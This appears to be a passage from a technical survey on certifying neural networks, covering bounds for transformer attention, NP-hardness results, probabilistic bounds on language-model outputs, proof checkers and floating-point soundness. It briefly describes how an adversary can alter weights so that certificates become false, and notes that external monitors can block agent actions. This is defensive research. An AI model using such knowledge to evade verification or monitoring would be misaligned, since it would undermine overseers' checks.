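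The pretrained model could also be used as a teacher, but so far a better teacher has not always produced a better student. In a preliminary test on TinyImageNet, De Palma swapped a teacher with 47.2% clean accuracy for a larger one with 50.9%. The student's certified accuracy fell from 27.4% to 26.1%, and its clean accuracy fell too. Teachers trained only on unaltered images also gave worse results, so an ordinary pretrained model would probably need adversarial training first.

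If the pretrained model cannot be changed, either verifiers must improve greatly or users must accept a weaker guarantee. Denoised smoothing provides a weaker guarantee by adding random noise to the input and putting a denoiser in front of the unchanged classifier. The guarantee is probabilistic and applies to the noise, denoiser and classifier together, not to the classifier alone.

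## Certificates for attention and language models

Language models are transformers, networks built around an operation called attention. Attention multiplies unknown quantities together, which a plain ReLU network never does. Researchers have extended convex relaxations to attention, but the resulting certificates cover small transformers or single components of larger ones.

### Why attention is hard to bound

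A transformer divides its input into tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image, and represents each one as a vector. Its layers contain attention heads, which combine information from different tokens, and small feedforward networks. For the position it is updating, a head computes a query vector q. It also computes a key vector kⱼ and a value vector vⱼ for every position j it can use. It then calculates

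sⱼ = q·kⱼ/√d, aⱼ = exp(sⱼ)/Σ exp(sₗ), and output = Σ aⱼvⱼ,

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The numbers sⱼ are the attention logits. The second step, softmax, turns them into positive weights aⱼ that add up to 1.

If the tokens can change, the query and the keys vary together, so each logit is a sum of products of unknowns. Softmax then couples all the positions, because raising one weight lowers the others. The last step multiplies the unknown weights by the unknown values.

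### Linear bounds for products

Bound propagation needs a linear upper and lower bound for each of these operations. Suppose q and k are single numbers between −1 and 1. Since 1 − k and q + 1 are never negative, neither is their product, and expanding it gives

qk ≤ q − k + 1.

The same argument with 1 − q and k + 1 gives qk ≤ k − q + 1. Each bound is a plane above the curved surface of the product. At q = k = 0 both planes give 1, although the product is 0.

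Which plane gives the tighter bound depends on the rest of the calculation. The maximum of qk + k − q is 1. The first plane gives exactly 1, while the second gives 1 + 2(k − q), which can reach 5. For qk + q − k, the two planes swap roles.

A standard transformer verifier from 2020 always uses the first plane. In May 2026, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, showed how to choose between them with existing ReLU methods. If U₁ and U₂ are the two upper bounds, the smaller one is

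U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂).

For any α from 0 to 1, replacing the ReLU with its lower bound α(U₁ − U₂) gives the linear bound (1 − α)U₁ + αU₂. A verifier can set α by the area rule or improve it by gradient descent, as α-CROWN does.

Liu and colleagues tested this on sentiment classifiers with one to six layers and hidden vectors of 512 numbers, and on TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language encoder. The absolute changes to one word's vector could add up to at most ε, while all other words stayed fixed. They report the largest ε they could certify for each sentence, rather than the share of sentences certified at a fixed ε. Optimising α made little difference with one layer. With six layers, it raised the certified ε to as much as 3.6 times that of the 2020 method, and on TinyBERT to as much as about 2.7 times. The average time for a six-layer model on one data set rose from 11 seconds to 16 minutes.

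### Exact bounds for softmax

The other May 2026 method deals with softmax. Suppose three positions have the values 10, 6 and 0, and each exp(sⱼ) can be anywhere from 1 to 2. The head's output is a weighted average of the values, and raising a logit moves the average towards that position's value. The output is therefore largest when positions with values above the average have their highest logits and those with values below it have their lowest.

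We can therefore find the maximum by sorting the values and raising their logits one at a time, starting with the logit of the largest value. Raising none gives 16/3, or about 5.33. Raising the first gives 26/4 = 6.5, raising the first two gives 32/5 = 6.4, and raising all three gives 5.33 again. The maximum is 6.5. For n positions, this method compares n + 1 cases instead of all 2ⁿ combinations of highest and lowest logits.

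Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) proved in *Vertex-Softmax* that this procedure is exact for fixed values and independent logit ranges, so no sound method that uses only this information can give a tighter bound. They added the procedure to CROWN and tested it on image classifiers with a single attention layer. Pixel values in the table range from 0 to 1.

| Images | Largest pixel change | Certified by CROWN | Certified with Vertex-Softmax |
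|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits 0 and 1, 16 patches | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| MNIST, digits 0 and 1, 49 patches | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| MNIST, all digits, 16 patches | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.02 | 5.6% | 14.0% |
| CIFAR-10 in grey | 0.01 | 0.4% | 2.6% |

The MNIST figures are shares of the correctly classified images, while the last two rows give shares of all images. The models in those two rows have four attention heads, token vectors of 32 numbers and a feedforward network after the attention layer. They classified only 70.8% of the clothing images and 34.6% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, which partly explains the low certified rates.

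The exact step took almost no time compared with computing the ranges of the logits and values. These ranges also cause much of the remaining looseness, because the method lets each logit and value take its worst possible number independently, although all of them depend on the same input. α-CROWN sometimes did better. On one multi-head model, it certified 41.0% of images, compared with 33.7% for Vertex-Softmax.

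### What makes certification NP-hard

In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (November 2026), Ataei determined which parts of this problem are hard. Ataei considers one attention head with fixed weights and lets each token vector vary within its own convex set. The goal is to bound a linear function of the head's output, such as the head's direct contribution to the model's preference for one next token over another.

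Ataei proved that finding the maximum is NP-hard even with two tokens and fixed values, if each token varies within a box. The output then rises with one logit, so maximising the output means maximising that logit. This amounts to maximising uᵀQw, where Q is a matrix and every entry of u and w lies between −1 and 1. The maximum occurs where every entry of u and w is −1 or 1. For a suitable Q, finding the best signs solves the maximum-cut problem, which asks how to divide the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups.

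The difficulty therefore comes from the product of query and key, not from softmax. Approximation is also hard, because unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always bound the maximum to within 1/200 of the output's range, even for heads whose logit varies by at most 2.

Both proofs rely on the corners of boxes. If the two tokens vary in balls centred at zero and the values are fixed, the largest logit follows from a standard matrix norm and is easy to compute. The complexity for balls is still open when there are more keys or the values vary.

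### Fixed queries and listed substitutions

If the query is fixed, each logit depends on only one token, and the exact maximum is easy to find. Let hⱼ be the contribution of value vⱼ to the quantity we want to bound. The output exceeds a number λ exactly when

Σ exp(sⱼ)(hⱼ − λ) > 0.

Each term involves one token, so we can maximise the terms separately, even if a token's logit and value vary together. If the maxima add up to a negative number, the output is below λ for every permitted input. With the values 10, 6 and 0 from before, λ = 7 gives 2·3 − 1 − 7 = −2, which proves that the output never reaches 7. The total is zero at λ = 6.5, which is the exact maximum of the output. Ataei's algorithm searches for this λ and also returns an input that attains the maximum.

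The same method works when each position has a list of permitted tokens, such as synonyms. For each candidate query token, the algorithm solves a fixed-query problem over the other positions. With 20 positions and ten candidates at each, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences, but the algorithm solves only ten fixed-query problems and computes about 1,900 logits.

This result is exact for an attention head when each token's vector can be chosen independently from a list. In later layers, each vector depends on several words. Replacing one word can change many vectors at once, so the vectors can no longer be chosen independently.

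### A relaxation with quadratic error

When the query varies over a convex set, Ataei uses a relaxation. Methods that treat the weights and values separately can pair a token's highest weight with its highest value, even when no input produces both. For small changes of radius ρ, the resulting error and the output's range are both proportional to ρ, so the bound overshoots by a fixed fraction of that range, however small the changes are.

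The new relaxation is a semidefinite program whose variables include the product of each attention weight aⱼ with the change in its own token. For softmax, it also uses the logarithm tⱼ of each weight. The condition aⱼ ≥ exp(tⱼ) is convex, so the relaxation can include it exactly using the exponential cone, a standard convex set. The condition aⱼ ≤ exp(tⱼ) is not convex, so the relaxation replaces the curve with the straight line between its endpoints.

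That line is very close to the curve when the range is small. If a weight lies between 0.45 and 0.55, the line is at most 0.0025 above the curve. Halving the range to 0.475–0.525 cuts the largest difference to a quarter of that, about 0.0006. Ataei proved that the relaxation's total error also shrinks at least as fast as ρ². A separate example has an error of exactly this order, so no general guarantee for this relaxation can achieve a higher power of ρ.

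One of the product constraints, (a − a_min)(a_max − a) ≥ 0 for every weight a, is essential. When Ataei replaced it with a weaker constraint in tests on small artificial heads, the error became nearly proportional to ρ again.

The solver's answer is not always a valid bound. In a preliminary run, it fell below a value the head could reach in 230 of 60,154 cases. Ataei therefore makes the solver's multipliers admissible and recomputes the bound from them by weak duality. The recomputed bound includes an allowance for rounding and a correction for any remaining positive eigenvalue.

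### Results on GPT-2 small

Ataei tested the method on all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. The comparison with bound propagation used five prompts and a position where each head reads five tokens. The table gives the median error as a percentage of the output's range. Changes are measured relative to the length of each token's vector.

| Query | Size of change | CROWN | α-CROWN | Conic certificate |
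|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.39% |
| Fixed | 2% | 25.5% | 19.9% | 4.8% |
| Varying | 0.1% | 8.3% | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Varying | 1% | 217% | 172% | 9.8% |

The conic certificate was tighter in all 5,760 comparisons, typically by a factor of four to twenty. With a fixed query, Ataei measured the errors against the exact maximum. With a varying query, Ataei measured them against the largest output a search found, so the true errors may be slightly smaller. Running α-CROWN for up to 500 steps on one prompt hardly changed the result.

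The new method is much slower than α-CROWN. A certificate with a varying query took about 22 seconds, compared with less than a second. With 13 tokens, the median time rose to 382 seconds. The matrix gains 193 rows per token, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens would need about 193,000 rows. Ataei describes a sparser relaxation whose size grows only linearly with the number of tokens, but has not measured how much accuracy it loses.

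The guarantee covers one attention head at a time. It assumes that the normalised vectors the head receives stay within small balls around their values for a known prompt, but it does not show which changes to the words would keep them there. It also covers only what the head adds directly to the model's internal vectors, and later layers can change the effect.

### Many layers

Published certificates cover several transformer layers at once, but only in small models. For example, Liu and colleagues certify six-layer classifiers against changes to one word's vector at a time. Their networks also use a simplified normalisation step that does not calculate a variance.

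Ataei's analysis helps explain why this is hard to extend to deeper models. Ordinary normalisation calculates the variance of a vector's entries (768 in GPT-2 small). If the vector varies within a ball, a method that bounds each entry separately treats the ball as a box, as the triangle relaxation did with the disc, and so overestimates the quadratic part of the variance by a factor of 767.

To measure the effect in GPT-2, Ataei subtracted the best linear approximation from a block (an attention layer with its feedforward network) and bounded the remainder. In 132 tests, the theory predicted that methods like CROWN would overestimate the remainder by a median factor of 140. For the smallest changes, CROWN's actual bounds were 1.3 to 2.3 times looser than predicted. These factors apply only to the nonlinear remainder, which is a small part of the block's output when changes are small. But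 a proof covering many blocks has to bound the remainder in each one, and Ataei leaves such proofs to future work. No published worst-case certificate appears to cover all the layers of a deployed language model.

### Known prompts and classes of prompts

Most of these certificates start from a known input and allow small changes to its vectors. For text, such a guarantee can mean little because, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, the ball around a word's vector may contain few meaningful words. They suggest combining their verifier with earlier methods that enclose a word's meaningful variants in a box. A certificate for the box covers all these variants, but also many vectors that correspond to no word. Certifying against a list of substitutions avoids these extra vectors, but still covers only variations of one prompt.

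A guarantee for every prompt in a class, such as all requests for help with a certain crime, is much harder to prove. It needs a formal definition of the class, and the class usually has too many members to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens.

If prompts can have any length, there may be no algorithm for the general problem. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) proved that it is undecidable whether any input makes a transformer produce a given output. Their proof applies to a common theoretical model that uses unlimited precision and gives weight only to the positions with the highest logits. Storing every number in a fixed number of bits makes the problem decidable, but it can still require more than polynomial time. Limiting the prompt's length also makes it decidable, and NP-complete if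 the permitted length counts towards the size of the problem.

In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) studied transformers in which each attention head selects exactly one position. They proved that for some of these networks, the shortest input that triggers a given output has a length doubly exponential in the network's size. Testing all short prompts would therefore miss that output.

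As with the earlier hardness results, a particular trained model may still be easy to certify. Sälzer and colleagues also note that incomplete methods are still possible. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes using automata theory to predict what different transformer architectures can do. But no published certificate appears to cover a large, natural class of prompts for a deployed language model.

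### Sampled outputs

A language model usually samples text one token at a time, so the same prompt can lead to many responses. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes guaranteed bounds on the probability that the response to one fixed prompt satisfies a specification. It builds a tree of possible responses and always extends the most likely unfinished one. Suppose the completed responses that satisfy the specification have a total probability of 60%, those that violate it have 15%, and the unfinished ones have the remaining 25%. The probability of an acceptable response is then between 60% and 85%. These bounds are valid no matter when the search stops.

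Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, at about two minutes per prompt. In one test, a separate classifier decided whether responses were toxic, and a model counted as safe on a prompt if at least 90% of the probability fell on acceptable responses. On 300 adversarial prompts, the method proved Qwen3-4B safe on 142 and unsafe on 54, and left the rest undecided. It proved Llama-3.3-70B safe on one prompt and unsafe on 279.

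This is a form of branch-and-bound, but it uses no relaxation or multipliers. The evidence is a list of responses and their probabilities under the model's unmodified sampling distribution. The guarantee does not cover other sampling settings or anything after the length limit of 16 or 32 tokens.

Long responses are hard to certify because even the most likely one can have a tiny probability. Suppose a model gives its preferred token a probability of 99% at every step. After 688 tokens, every sequence has a probability below 0.001, the tolerance Wadhwa and colleagues used for toxicity, so the search would stop before completing any 1,000-token response. So far, these certificates work only for short sampled outputs.

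### Tool use over many steps

An agent uses its output to take actions, such as running a program or opening a web page, and the results become part of its next input. A worst-case guarantee would need to cover every output the model could sample and every response its tools could return. Wadhwa and colleagues describe the existing certificates for tool selection and multi-turn conversations as statistical.

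Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi describe another approach, in which software outside the model checks each action against explicit rules. Such a monitor can block a forbidden action regardless of how the model chose it, but does not prove that the model itself behaves acceptably. No published worst-case certificate for a model appears to cover tool use over many steps.

### Parameter count

In the VNN-COMP results, certificates based on relaxations have covered VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but only for selected properties. BEAVER works on models with 70 billion parameters because it runs the model on one known sequence at a time, so every intermediate number is known. A certificate for a set of prompts has to bound every intermediate number that can vary. In GPT-2 small, the size of Ataei's certificate depends on the dimensions of one head and the number of tokens,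 not on the model's total number of parameters. Checking larger models head by head is therefore possible in principle, but someone would still have to combine the results into a bound on the model's output.

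## Checking a certificate and matching it to the running system

A verifier's answer that no violation exists is not by itself a proof. Verifiers are large programs that usually compute with rounded numbers, and some tools in the competition declared false properties true. Even short programs can have errors. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports two programming errors and a rounding problem in an earlier certifier whose test is very simple. One error made the certifier badly underestimate how sensitive some networks were to their inputs. The certifier reported that one digit classifier was both correct and robust on 98.42% of 10,000 test images, but attacks within the certified radius succeeded on 8,682 of the images it had certified.

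### A proof tree with a Farkas vector at each leaf

Marabou, a verifier that combines linear programming with case splitting, can write down a proof as it works. The network y = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between 0 and 1, shows what such a proof contains. To prove that y stays below 1.2, suppose that y ≥ 1.2 and derive a contradiction. Let s be the ReLU's input and z its output. Marabou adds a variable a for the difference z − s, which is never negative. The network then consists of three equations:

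E₁: x₁ − x₂ − s = 0

E₂: x₂ + z − y = 0

E₃: z − s − a = 0

Splitting on the neuron changes only the limits on the variables. If it is active, s ≥ 0 and a ≤ 0. If it is inactive, s ≤ 0 and z ≤ 0. Each leaf has one weight for each equation:

| Leaf | Weights on E₁, E₂, E₃ | Weighted sum | Largest possible left-hand side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 1, 1, −1 | x₁ + a − y = 0 | 1 + 0 − 1.2 = −0.2 |
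| Inactive | 0, 1, 0 | x₂ + z − y = 0 | 1 + 0 − 1.2 = −0.2 |

A quantity that is at most −0.2 cannot equal 0, so both cases are impossible.

Marabou stores only the weights on the equations, because the multipliers on the limits follow from them. Each variable's multiplier is the absolute value of its coefficient in the weighted sum of the equations, and it applies to the upper limit if the coefficient is positive and to the lower limit if it is negative. At the active leaf, the multipliers on x₁ ≤ 1, a ≤ 0 and y ≥ 1.2 are all 1. Together with the weights, these multipliers form an ordinary Farkas vector.

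A checker for the whole tree has to confirm that:

- the constraints at the root describe the right network, input set and specification;
- every split has one branch for the active state and one for the inactive state of the same neuron;
- no multiplier on an inequality is negative (weights on equations may have either sign);
- all the variables cancel in the weighted sum at each leaf;
- the remaining numbers contradict each other, as in 0 ≤ −0.2.

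The leaves together prove the specification because every run of the network falls into one of the branches. Gokavarapu proves the same rule for splits of the input set.

Proofs in practice also contain lemmas. For example, if the equations imply that a ReLU neuron's input is at most 0, its output must be 0. This follows from the definition of a ReLU, not from adding up linear constraints, so the lemma needs both a vector that proves the bound on the input and a rule about ReLUs built into the checker. A lemma's proof may use only earlier lemmas, which prevents circular proofs.

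### Exact fractions and small errors

Every ordinary floating-point number is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two, so converting a solver's multipliers to fractions introduces no error. But the solver rounded while computing them, so the variables may not cancel exactly. Gokavarapu's certificate format, from December 2025, requires exact cancellation. It also puts each inequality into a standard form with whole numbers, so that x/2 + y/3 ≤ 5/6, for example, becomes 3x + 2y ≤ 5. Two copies of the same inequality then look identical, which helps keep the proof short.

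A vector with a small error can often be repaired by using the limits on the variables. Suppose the solver returned 1.001 instead of 1 as the weight on E₁ at the active leaf. The sum becomes

1.001x₁ − 0.001x₂ − 0.001s + a − y = 0.

Since x₂ and s are at least 0 here, the left-hand side is at most 1.001 − 1.2 = −0.199. The contradiction is weaker by 0.001 but still holds. In general, a leftover coefficient r on a variable between l and u adds at most the larger of rl and ru. If an inequality has a slightly negative multiplier, the checker can set that multiplier to zero and bound the resulting leftovers the same way.

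The repair fails when the proof's margin is too small. If the claim to refute were y ≥ 1.0005, the faulty weight would give a total of +0.0005 and no contradiction. The exact weights would still refute the claim, with a total of −0.0005, so the solver would have to compute the vector more accurately.

### How long the proofs are

Marabou records lemmas as it finds them, and many turn out to be useless. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) removes them by working backwards from each leaf. Its algorithm finds the lemmas that supplied the limits used in the leaf's contradiction, then the lemmas those depend on, and deletes the rest. It also removes lemmas that the contradiction can hold without. For example, if a leaf's total is −2 and replacing a lemma's limit with the original, looser one raises it to −1, the total is still negative, so the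 leaf doesn't need that lemma.

The table gives averages for one version of the algorithm. Each vector proves a lemma or closes a leaf.

| Networks | Vectors before | Vectors after | Checking before | Checking after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 300 neurons | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66.4 s | 7.8 s |
| Controllers, 65–198 neurons | 163,592 | 51,284 | 13.8 s | 2.6 s |
| MNIST, 1,750 neurons | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633 s | 266 s |
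| Sentence classifiers, 128 neurons | 55,067 | 10,119 | 5.9 s | 1.0 s |
| Wine classifier, 112 neurons | 55,343 | 34,853 | 2.7 s | 1.9 s |

The number of vectors does not reliably predict the checking time. The MNIST proofs had the fewest vectors but took by far the longest to check, probably because a larger network has more equations and so longer vectors. Before minimisation, finding these proofs took 1,278 seconds on average, and checking them took even longer. Minimisation increased the time to find them by 24% but reduced the checking time by 84%.

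Marabou ran out of memory on 57 of 180 ACAS Xu problems when it kept unused lemmas. Deleting them, without the step that exploits spare room, eliminated these failures and raised the number of proved properties from 82 to 107.

### An independent checker

These experiments used Marabou's own checker. Researchers had formally proved a separate checker correct, but it lacked support for common optimisations and handled only small networks. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) combines Marabou with a standard logic solver and writes its proofs in Alethe, an existing format for automated reasoning tools. Carcara, a general-purpose checker for Alethe proofs, then checks them with exact arithmetic. Nobody has formally verified Carcara, but it is much smaller than PICID and has no part in the search.

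PICID computes the multipliers on the variables' bounds exactly, so the variables always cancel. If a vector still fails to give a contradiction, PICID marks that step as a hole, and Carcara checks everything else. The user can then see which case still needs a proof.

On ACAS Xu, PICID with 16 processor cores reported that 110 properties hold. Carcara confirmed 98 of the proofs and ran out of time or memory on 11, and the remaining proof had a hole. Finding a proof took 618 seconds on average, and checking it on a single thread took 1,014 seconds. On MNIST networks with 512 to 1,024 neurons, Carcara confirmed 207 of 215 results. PICID had settled the other eight during preprocessing, which its proofs do not cover.

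The controller benchmark shows why checking is worthwhile. Without parallel search, PICID claimed that eight properties hold. Carcara confirmed five of the proofs, rejected two, and found a hole in the other. On one problem, PICID wrongly reported that no violation existed, while Marabou reported one. The holes in PICID's proof marked the cases where the error could have arisen.

PICID handles only ReLU networks. It does not use the bound propagation behind the leading verifiers, because Isac and colleagues consider those methods harder to prove. NeuralSAT does use bound propagation, and it reported 135 ACAS Xu properties as verified. Its own checker confirmed 58 of them and ran out of time or memory on 22, and the other 55 had no proof to check. The checker also relies on a floating-point mixed-integer solver, so it can have the same rounding problems as the verifier.

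### Proving the certifier correct

If a certifier is simple enough, someone can prove that its code is correct and then rely on all its answers. Tobler and colleagues did this in Dafny, a programming language whose compiler checks proofs about the code. They estimate that proving a program correct takes about ten times as much effort as writing it, so they chose a method that needs little code.

Their certifier uses a Lipschitz bound instead of dual multipliers. For each pair of labels, it computes a number L such that the gap between the network's outputs for those labels changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs. If the correct label leads every other label by more than ε times the L for that pair, no input change of length at most ε can alter the result.

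To compute L, the certifier needs an upper bound on how much each weight matrix M can stretch a vector. The earlier certifier used power iteration, which approaches this number from below, so stopping early could give a false certificate. Tobler and colleagues used Gram iteration, which approaches it from above. Write ‖M‖ for the largest stretching factor and ‖M‖_F for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Since ‖M‖² = ‖MᵀM‖ and ‖M‖ is never larger than ‖M‖_F,

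‖M‖ ≤ √‖MᵀM‖_F,

and repeating the step tightens the bound. For the 2 × 2 identity matrix, whose stretching factor is 1, the bounds are 1.41, 1.19 and 1.09. As with dual multipliers, the search can stop at any time.

The certifier computes with exact fractions, shortens them to 16 decimal places at each iteration and adds the resulting error to the bound. For an MNIST network with eight layers of 128 neurons, computing L took 17 minutes. Checking each output then took about 8 milliseconds, and the certifier proved 95.74% of the test outputs robust to changes of length 0.3. The unverified certifier reported 95.76%. A CIFAR-10 network took 19 hours, and only 36% of its test images were both correctly classified and certified. These networks had no biases and were trained to keep L small. The Dafny proof also assumes the two facts about matrix norms used above.

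*Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) checks the mathematics of a certifier instead of its code. A developer writes the bounding rules in a small special-purpose language, and a tool called ProveSound tries to prove them sound for networks of any architecture. This can find a wrong rule before anyone uses it. A programmer could still make a mistake when turning a correct rule into fast code, so each answer would still need checking.

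### TorchLean

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant in which a small core program, the kernel, checks every step of a proof. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to define neural networks, run them and state theorems about them. It represents a network as a graph of operations with a precise mathematical meaning, and execution and verification both refer to this graph.

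TorchLean accepts certificates in a format based on α,β-CROWN. A certificate contains the range of each neuron's input, linear bounds for each operation, and the slopes α for unstable neurons. It can also list neurons fixed as active or inactive, as long as this agrees with their ranges. The checker repeats each bounding step in Lean and rejects the certificate if the results don't match. The full optimisation and branch-and-bound search of α,β-CROWN do not yet run inside Lean.

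On 30 MNIST verification problems, interval arithmetic alone proved no properties. The Lean implementation of CROWN proved 6 in 23 seconds, and optimising the slopes did not change that total. An external α-CROWN solver proved 13 in about 8 seconds, but its results count as Lean-checked only after the checker has replayed the solver's certificates.

Several parts of the process remain outside the kernel's guarantee:

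| Component | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|
| Import from other formats | That a Python script converted the network and specification correctly |
| Lean's fast floating-point numbers | That their results are right, since the kernel cannot reason about them |
| Graphics-processor code | That it computes the operations defined in Lean |
| External library for functions such as the exponential | That the ranges it returns are correct |

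The MNIST runs used the fast floating-point numbers, so the correctness of these results depends on more than the kernel. TorchLean also has an exact model of 32-bit arithmetic, but it is slow. One stage of a search for a safe controller took about 0.015 seconds in Python and 1,212 seconds with this model.

### Is proof length still the obstacle?

Proof assistants can now handle very long proofs. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof of 17 million lines. An average minimised ACAS Xu proof has about 53,000 vectors of roughly 600 entries each, or at most 32 million numbers. Checking them takes only simple arithmetic, so proofs of this length are no longer a serious obstacle.

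But proof length matters when the relaxation is loose. At the ACAS Xu rate of 0.15 milliseconds per vector, checking the 2³⁰ leaves for the earlier sum of 50 small networks would take around 44 hours. Ten more splits on every path would increase this to five years. The joint constraints used in that example would avoid this by making splitting unnecessary.

The relaxation gap is therefore the more basic obstacle, and it often causes long proofs. A more immediate problem, which engineering work can solve, is that independent checkers don't yet support all the methods the fastest verifiers use.

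### The running network is a different function

Even a perfect proof about the network's equations may not describe the deployed network, because computers round after almost every operation. The order of operations then affects the result. In 64-bit arithmetic,

(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0, but (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1.

The first calculation loses the 1 because 2⁵³ + 1 needs one more binary digit than the format can store. Ten numbers can be added in more than 34 million ways, and a network layer often adds hundreds. Graphics processors divide such sums among many parallel units, so the order can depend on the hardware and software, and sometimes changes from one run to the next.

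*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if it correctly bounds the network in real-number arithmetic, and practically sound if it bounds every output that the deployed network can produce. The paper proves that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness. In the sum above, for example, a careful verifier that adds in the second order obtains the interval [1, 1], which contains the true answer, but a deployed program that adds in the first order outputs 0, which is outside the interval.

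Making the verifier more precise does not help, because it still analyzes the real-number network rather than the deployed one. Szász and colleagues tested several well-known verifiers on networks designed to behave differently once deployed, and all of them gave wrong results. They also argue that achieving practical soundness takes much more computation.

The danger seems much smaller for networks that nobody has tampered with. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for false certificates from the certifier that Tobler and colleagues had formally verified. On three normally trained image classifiers, false certificates existed only for changes of length 0.000002 or less, at inputs chosen to lie very close to a decision boundary. A search at the usual radii found no false certificate for any test image.

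The results changed when Murray acted as an adversary and altered the weights of the three networks in ways that barely affected their accuracy or their certificates. The search then refuted 24 certificates for MNIST images (0.25% of those certified), 204 for Fashion-MNIST (2.5%) and 370 for CIFAR-10 (7.9%). The certifier's code was correct and its arithmetic exact, but its theorem assumed that the network computes in real numbers, without rounding. A buyer who does not trust the supplier therefore needs a certificate that also covers rounding.

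### Adding rounding error to the bound

One solution is to calculate how far rounding can move the output. Suppose the running network's score exceeds the real-number score by at most D for every input in X. Then proving that the maximum of g is at most −D, instead of 0, guarantees that the running network is also safe. This works for dual certificates as well as Lipschitz bounds.

In 32-bit arithmetic, one operation normally has a relative error of at most 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006. For a sum of n products, the standard estimate of the total rounding error is about n times this bound, multiplied by the sum of the products' absolute values. The estimate holds for any order of addition, so it also covers parallel hardware if each operation rounds in the standard way, but not a processor that switches to a less precise format without notice. The errors from each layer pass through the later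 layers, which can enlarge them.

Murray's certifier uses this approach. It keeps the real-number Lipschitz constant and adds a separate bound on the rounding error over all permitted inputs. A larger Lipschitz constant could not replace this bound, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount even when two inputs are extremely close. The method also has to prove that no number becomes too large for the format.

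The extra margin eliminated few certificates on the test networks, except on the CIFAR-10 network. Running that network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment gave a tighter error bound and recovered most of the lost certificates. Checking an input took milliseconds. For comparison, Murray tested GPUPoly, an older bound-propagation verifier that also accounts for floating-point rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, GPUPoly certified almost no inputs on four of five image classifiers.

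Murray's certifier works for fully connected ReLU networks. Murray proved its theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the program that issues the certificates is unverified Python.

### Changing the arithmetic instead

An engineer can also make the running network easier to describe by using fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number as a whole number of small units, such as thousandths. Adding whole numbers is exact in any order as long as the result fits the available space, so only multiplying and converting the weights cause rounding. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a possible route to practical soundness because its rounding error has a known limit.

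The converted network has a smaller range of numbers than the original and may be less accurate. The engineer has to choose the units, prove that no sum overflows and certify the converted network. Very coarse number formats can also make verification harder, as the competition's binarised traffic-sign networks suggest.

A third option is to fix the order of the operations with deterministic kernels, which are low-level routines that always perform the same calculation in the same order. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic bounds the floating-point result of a sum if it adds the terms in the order that produces the extreme value. Deterministic kernels allow only one order, so the verifier can use that one.

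Fixing the order of every sum can slow graphics processors, which get some of their speed from adding numbers in whatever order is fastest. It also ties the certificate to one set of routines, so a software update or a new processor may require a new certificate. The verifier has to use the same order, which rules out many of its own shortcuts. For most networks, an error bound that covers every order is probably more practical, unless the certificate has almost no margin.

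### Mistakes outside the arithmetic

The two networks can differ because of ordinary software errors as well as rounding. George and colleagues list errors that can change the function without causing a crash. An exported file might omit a step that depends on the input, or the running program might pad the edges of an image differently. In a language model, a faulty attention mask could let information from later tokens affect earlier ones. A certificate for the network with the wrong padding is valid for that network but doesn't cover the one in use.

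A checker can catch some of these errors if it builds the constraints itself from the deployed weights and the code that prepares the inputs. If it only reads a list of inequalities supplied by the verifier, it can confirm that they contradict each other but cannot check whether they describe the deployed network.

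## Weaker evidence when a worst-case proof is out of reach

Nobody can yet produce certificates for deployed language models, so a certificate checker is of no use for them, but developers can still gather weaker evidence. Random sampling bounds how often a model fails under one chosen distribution. Understanding a small network's mechanism can shorten proofs about its average accuracy. Heuristic explanations give an estimate without a proof, and later findings can overturn it.

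### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add independent normal noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel. Suppose the original classifier gives label A to at least a fraction p of the noisy copies, with p above 1/2. The majority label then stays the same for every change to the image with a Euclidean length below

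R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.5 and p = 84%, the radius is about 0.5. Raising p to 97.7% doubles it.

The proof finds the worst classifier that fits the measured p. Changing the image by δ shifts all its noisy copies by δ. Of all classifiers that give label A to a fraction p of the original copies, the one that loses the most votes for A after the shift has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Its share of votes for A becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above 1/2 as long as ‖δ‖ is below R. The bound therefore holds for a network of any size or design, and no bound that uses only p and σ can be better.

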